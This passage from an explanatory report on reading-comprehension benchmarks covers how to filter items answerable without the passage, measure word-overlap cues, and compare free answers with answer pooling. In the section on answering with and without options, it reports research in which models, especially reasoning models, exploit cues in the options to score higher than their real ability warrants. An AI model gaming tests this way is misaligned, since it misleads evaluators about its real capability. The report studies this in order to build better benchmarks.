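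They also compared each filter with random removal of the same number of questions, which is a useful control. On VSI-Bench, a video benchmark, they used handwritten rules for each question type to remove 54% of the questions. For a model trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between its scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left the gap at 12.4. The automated filter, run within each question type, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, so the handwritten rules worked better here.

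### Checking a filtered set with something new

The invented benchmark has a win rate of exactly 25% after filtering, whatever other cues remain, because the filter was designed to produce that rate. More generally, a set will look clean on the statistic used to filter it. Suppose someone guesses at random on 1,000 four-option items and the author drops every item the guesser got right. The original guesses score zero on the remaining items, but new random guesses would score about 25%.

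Filtering balances the remaining items on the measure used to select them, but they may still be answerable through copied phrases, the sentence-finding method or general knowledge. The author therefore needs a check that played no part in the selection. This could be the sliding window or a regression on several features, tested on held-out items, if the author filtered on single-word overlap, or a different model if the author filtered with one set of models.

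For Belebele, the bag-of-words regression is a more independent check than the t-tests, although it ignores the passage. The evidence for OneStopQA is better, because Berzak and colleagues piloted the questions on people and later tested the finished benchmark with RoBERTa and a new group of people. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* tested the QuALITY questions that survived screening on Qwen3-8B, which had not been used in the screening. The model scored 33% without the passages, so the filter had missed some cues or some questions answerable from general knowledge. The screening models' own scores on the surviving questions would have been misleadingly low.

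#### When the filter depends on one model

A filter based on a single model may remove only the items that this model can guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that removing the items one model could answer from the options alone left 67.8% of a bank of legal exam questions. With the questions hidden, that model's score fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which had no role in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly.

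The choice of filtering model can also distort comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. But the models' ranking depended on which one was used as the filter, and all but the weakest fell several places on the sets they had filtered.

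Some of this instability is noise. On one sentence-pair dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few items can reverse the models' order. But noise doesn't explain why the model used for filtering almost always drops relative to the others.

The best remedy is to filter with several unrelated models and keep at least one other for the final check. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. Pang and colleagues avoided the problem by using human searchers, partly because they wanted QuALITY to suit a full range of models.

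#### What the remaining items cover

Removing items can change a test's subject matter as well as its difficulty. In QuALITY, searchers missed 55% of the questions on Project Gutenberg stories but only 26% of those on miscellaneous nonfiction. Keeping only the hard questions would raise the stories' share of the benchmark from 75% to 82% and halve the miscellaneous share, from 8% to 4%. The mix of question types would hardly change. "Why" questions, for example, were almost equally common in the hard and easy halves.

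VSI-Bench changed much more, with the handwritten rules removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones. A fixed quota for each type of question limits such shifts but keeps some items that leak their answers.

Filters that favor difficult items also favor faulty ones. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models selected examples on which human annotators agreed less. Using several models doesn't solve this, because they can all miss an item whose answer key is wrong. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark with computer-generated questions, uses four screening models and treats questions that all four miss as possibly ambiguous or invalid. Of its 2,200 candidate questions, human reviewers received the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly, including 147 that all four missed. After any filter that favors difficult items, people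 with full access to the passage should answer a sample of the remaining ones.

### Dropping, revising or labeling

Dropping failed items is the simplest choice while a benchmark is in preparation and has items to spare. It suits questions that nobody can repair, such as those made ambiguous by an ambiguous passage. It works badly when most items fail, as on RACE, or when the failures are concentrated in a question type the test needs.

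Revising an item is usually better than deleting it when the author can identify the fault. Deleting Mara's original item would lose a reasonable question when only the distractors need replacing. But a revised item is in effect a new item and can have new faults, so it needs to go through the overlap counts and the guessing test again. OneStopQA's writers, for example, adjusted the length of the options after the pilot, so the pilot results don't exactly apply to the final wording.

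Labeling questions by difficulty is the least disruptive way to revise a benchmark that people already use. ReClor and QuALITY both keep every valid question and mark which ones are hard, so researchers can report a score for each subset and still compare the total with older results. These labels become outdated as models improve. ReClor's easy set contains the questions whose answers five models from 2018 and 2019 could guess from the options alone, and a current model can probably guess some of the hard set as well. Authors can update the labels without changing the questions, as long as they date each version.

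An author who removes items from a published benchmark should release the result under a new name. Brown and colleagues did this with their reduced VSI-Bench because the mix of questions had changed so much that scores on the two versions weren't interchangeable.

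## What overlap cues mean for the scores of current models

A benchmark can contain an overlap cue that a model never uses. On Mara's original item, a model that understood the passage and one that only matched words would both choose "The river flooded the street". Telling them apart requires items where understanding the passage and matching words lead to different options.

### Splitting accuracy by overlap

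The cheapest check needs no new items. The author separates the items whose correct option has the highest overlap with the passage from those where a distractor does, and calculates the model's accuracy on each group. (Ties can go in a third group.) Here are invented results for two models on 1,000 items:

| | Correct option has the highest overlap (400 items) | A distractor has the highest overlap (600 items) | All items |
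|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 96% | 84% | 88.8% |
| Model Y | 90% | 88% | 88.8% |

Model X's gap is 12 points, with a standard error of 1.8, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Model Y's gap of 2 points is about one standard error. The two models tie only because the correct option has the highest overlap in 40% of this benchmark's items. If that share were 25% and accuracy within each group stayed the same, X would score 87.0% and Y 88.5%.

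X gets 96 of the 600 items wrong. If overlap had no influence, about 32 of those errors would fall on the distractor with the highest overlap. A count of 70 would suggest that overlap influenced X's choices, but that distractor may also be the most plausible one. The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also warns that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made.

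The gap may reflect difficulty. When a distractor has the highest overlap, the writer has often reworded the correct option or made it depend on an inference, and has used the passage's words in a wrong answer. Such items are also harder for readers who don't use the shortcut. The difficulty scheme that Zyrianova and colleagues applied to RACE assigns 51.7% of its possible points to the type of match between question and text, the type of information requested and the plausibility of the distractors. Model X might be bad at paraphrases, which is a real reading weakness, not a shortcut. Giving people the same items helps to check this. If careful readers also drop by 12 points, X's gap needs no explanation beyond the difficulty of the items.

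Comparing whole datasets gives weaker evidence still. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B did best on the sentence-pair datasets whose two sentences were most alike, measured by the number of single-character edits between them. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of overlap from that of length.

### A split from 2018

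In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) made a related split of the questions in 12 datasets, based on whether the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. For multiple-choice items, they treated the part of the passage most similar to the correct option as the answer's location. They tested the Gated-Attention Reader, a neural network from 2017.

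| Benchmark | Answer in the most similar sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| RACE | 40.8% | 43.3% |
| MCScript (everyday activities, two options) | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| ARC-Easy (science exams) | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 31.6% | 29.4% |

On the three reading benchmarks, the model did slightly worse when the answer was in the matching sentence, but none of the differences exceeds about 1.5 standard errors, so they don't show a clear effect. On SQuAD, where the answer is text copied from the passage, a different model gave exactly the right answer 71.4% of the time when the answer was in the matching sentence and 56.6% of the time when it wasn't.

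MCTest did have a usable cue, but the Gated-Attention Reader failed to use it. The model scored only 34.3% on MCTest overall, far below what the sliding window, a much simpler program, had scored five years earlier. The split also doesn't account for the distractors. If they appear in the same sentence as the answer, finding that sentence isn't enough to pick the right option.

Sugawara and colleagues suspected an overlap cue for another reason. The model scored 36.4% on RACE when given only the first word of each question, compared with 42.7% when given the full question. They inferred that in the questions it answered correctly, the distractors appeared in the passage less than the correct option did, or not at all.

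### Changing the overlap and testing again

Editing items gives stronger evidence than sorting them, because each item is compared with itself. The passage and question stay in view throughout.

One edit adds a distractor copied from the passage. In Mara's original item, "Her brother kept the original ovens" could replace the option about parking. It is true but doesn't explain the move, so a good reader should reject it. A model might choose it because its words match the passage, or because it is true. To separate these causes, the author can run another version with "A sibling still has those first baking machines", which means much the same but shares no words with the passage. Any extra errors on the copied version are then probably due to its wording.

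The other edit rewords the correct option, with the same kind of control and paired comparison as in the tests without the passage. "Water had covered all nearby roads" shares no words with the passage, while the control, "The river had flooded the street", shares five of its six. People should also answer both versions, in case one is harder to understand.

A model that gets nearly every item right may make no new errors when the overlap changes, even if overlap influences it. If the model's probabilities are available, the author can check whether the probability of the correct option falls.

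### What recent experiments tested instead

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made either edit to a multiple-choice reading benchmark. The nearest ones changed something else.

In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025), every model tested, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, scored higher when the correct option was lengthened and lower when a distractor was lengthened. Models also tended to choose the correct option when all the distractors were longer, so they weren't simply picking the longest. The same method would suit an overlap experiment, which would need to keep option length constant.

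*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded questions but left the options unchanged. Rewording a question can affect how well it matches the options, but not how well the correct option matches a passage.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) asked models to accept or reject distractors from English exams, each presented with an argument in its favor. Models that answered the original questions well, including GPT-5, did notably worse at this, especially when a distractor was partly true. They may have accepted distractors largely because of the arguments, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of copied words.

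The clearest evidence that matching words help current models comes from tests that require finding a fact in a long text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the sentence needed to answer them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% in long ones. Adding literal matches made the task much easier, while putting them in misleading places greatly lowered accuracy. Small models still struggle on this benchmark. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000.

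These results concern overlap between the question and the passage. They suggest that a model would find the sentence about Mara's flood more easily if the question repeated the passage's wording, but not that it would then prefer an answer option copied from the passage.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words affect how models represent text at every depth, even in models trained to compare meanings. A model therefore has the information needed to use an overlap cue, but no one has measured how many points such a cue gains it on a reading benchmark.

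### How much room is left on the main benchmarks

The September 2026 paper *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* has recent scores for 11 models on RACE and QuALITY, including these five:

| Model | RACE | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 76.6% |

The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these aren't their best possible scores. The QuALITY questions are those left after the paper's filter removed items answerable without the article.

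A rough calculation shows how much overlap could add. Suppose a model can answer a share *r* of the items by reading and falls back on word matching for the rest. If matching alone is right a share *w* of the time, the gain over random guessing is

$$(1-r)(w-0.25)$$

Using the simple matching scores reported earlier for *w* gives:

| Benchmark | Matching alone | Gain if the model can read half the items | Gain if it can read 90% |
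|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500) | 56.7% | 15.9 points | 3.2 points |
| RACE | 33.9% | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
| QuALITY | 26.6% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |

The estimates could be too high because matching probably works less well on items a model can't answer by reading. They could also be too low, since a model may match words more effectively than these solvers do. On QuALITY, Pang and colleagues noted that more correct options than distractors consist entirely of words from the article, but argued that models can't exploit this because correct options tie with distractors.

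Overlap is unlikely to explain the 3.9-point difference between the top two models on QuALITY. On RACE, the top two differ by only half a point, or two questions out of 380. A small overlap cue could reverse their order, but so could chance, because each score has a standard error of about one point.

Several models now score above 88.8% on RACE, the score Berzak and colleagues estimated a perfect reader would get, given the benchmark's faulty items. The samples may differ, or the estimate may be too low. Models may also have memorized answers or learned what exam writers prefer. According to work cited by Balepur and colleagues in their critique of multiple-choice evaluation, 45% of RACE's test set was in GPT-3's training data. Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 67.4% of these RACE items right without the passages. Memorization and learned preferences could inflate scores much more than word matching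 could.

The developers of the strongest models do not seem to have published 2026 results for Belebele. Wizwand's *Reading Comprehension on Belebele Korean (test)*, a leaderboard page that collects results from elsewhere, lists 90% for Trinity Large and 84% for Qwen3-8B in February 2026. Its *Reading Comprehension on Belebele Hindi* lists 84% and 74% for the same models. Differences this large are hard to attribute to a word-overlap cue that was at most a few points strong in English, although the cue could be stronger in Korean or Hindi.

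The scoring method can affect a model's score more than overlap cues do. *Arkios* (2026) describes a small English–Nepali model that scored 23.6% on Belebele in English when it had to choose a letter, and 38.7% when the researchers scored the text of the options. Scoring the text could introduce its own overlap problem, since language models often assign a higher probability to words they have just seen.

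Cues have more room to raise scores on harder benchmarks. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on which the best of 28 models scored 59.4%. Some of its questions come from SQuAD, so their correct options are copied from the passage, while GPT-4o wrote the distractors. Counting the word overlap in those items would be sensible before comparing models on them.

### Answering with and without the options

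If a model relies on cues in the options, hiding the options should lower its score. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the model saw the options before it reasoned, and in another it had to produce the answer itself.

A lower score without options is partly expected, because the model can no longer guess. With *k* options, the researchers define exploitation as

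$$E=\left(A_{\text{options}}-\frac{1}{k}\right)-A_{\text{free}}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where the two *A*s are accuracy with and without the options. A model that scores 60% unaided would reach 70% on four-option questions by guessing whenever it didn't know. If it scores 90% with the options, *E* is 20 points.

Before this correction, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options than without them. Models trained to reason at length generally exploited the options most. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then picking the nearest option, which is an innocent use of the options, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

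Very little of this applies to reading tests. The study includes RACE as part of a larger collection called Open-LLM, but the printed prompts have space only for the question and options, not for a passage. The code for grading free answers compares numbers and algebraic expressions, so the main comparison probably includes few questions with sentence-long answers. The study also doesn't isolate overlap, because hiding the options removes every cue they carry, along with legitimate help such as a reminder of what kind of answer is needed.

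In another of its conditions, the researchers replaced the correct option with "No other option is correct" in a quarter of the four-option questions. This would suit an overlap experiment. If an author made the same change to Mara's harder item, which has two copied distractors, a model that understood the passage should choose the new option, while a word matcher would choose the bakery or the ovens.

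### Free answers

A benchmark author can also have models write their own answers instead of picking from four options. This removes the cues in the options, such as one matching the passage better, standing out from the rest or being longer. But the question can still share words with the passage, so a program could find the sentence containing "moved" and "shop" and copy it out. Many graders would accept that sentence, "The river flooded the street two years later, and she moved the shop to the old mill", as an answer to Mara's question. General knowledge can also still help.

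Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without their options. After Raman and colleagues removed questions that referred to their options or ended mid-sentence, 62.8% of the Open-LLM collection remained. Other questions become too open without options, because they allow reasonable answers that the reference answer doesn't mention. "She wanted a bigger shop" is wrong, for example, but "She wanted to be somewhere safer" is reasonable and isn't in the reference answer.

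Grading then adds errors. An exact-match program would reject "because of a flood", so researchers often have a language model compare each answer with the reference. In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades matched a person's on 98.3% of 120 answers to questions about documents, and GPT-4o's on 96.0% of 500. With only 120 answers, the true rate of disagreement with a person could be as high as about 6%, which is more than the difference between the top models on RACE. A grader might also favor answers that repeat the reference's wording, which would reward word overlap again. An author can test for this by having the grader score correct paraphrases and wrong answers made from the reference's words.

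A compromise is to let the model answer freely, then show it the options and ask for only a letter. Scoring stays exact, and Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. But models sometimes reached the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. Reasoning models also can't be limited to a single letter, so they may start eliminating options once they see them.

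### Answer pooling

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* keeps the options but combines those from several questions about one passage into a single list, a method called answer pooling. The model must match each question with an option, using each option at most once. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20.

Pooling the answer options from five four-option questions weakens an overlap cue without removing it. Suppose that in all five questions the correct option is copied from the passage and the distractors are invented. A program that only matches words gets every question right in the ordinary format. In the pool, it can still pick out the five copied options, but if it assigns them to questions at random, it will get 20% right on average, compared with 5% for guessing among all 20 options. A program that also matches each question to a sentence in the passage could do much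 better.

Every model scored lower with pooled options. On QuALITY the loss ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The paper calls this loss the elimination credit, the points a model had gained by ruling out a question's own distractors. The credit includes any benefit from overlap, but the paper doesn't measure that benefit separately.

The longer prompt might also have made the task harder. The researchers tested this by replacing all the distractors with correct answers from other groups of questions, keeping the list the same length. Every text model then scored at least as well as on the ordinary QuALITY items. The added length therefore probably doesn't lower scores much, but the test could miss a small effect because answers about other stories are easy to reject.

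Pooling can also create ambiguity, because an option written as a distractor for one question may correctly answer another. Screening models flagged 7.5% of the pooled QuALITY questions for having another possible answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched every question correctly in 56.2% of the groups with no flagged questions, compared with 52.0% of all groups. Pooling also shows the model several questions at once, which can reveal part of the passage's content. Removing the passages reduced accuracy on RACE by 43% of its original value in the ordinary format and by 37% with pooling, so pooling didn't make the test depend more on reading.

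Pooling has had a modest effect on rankings so far. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format and trailed it by 2.1 with pooling. But regrouping the questions could move a score by up to 3 points, so the new order may not be reliable. Pooling takes little effort to try on a benchmark with several questions per passage, and it can be scored without a judge. For a benchmark like MC500, where the correct option often matches the passage best, free answers remove that cue more completely.
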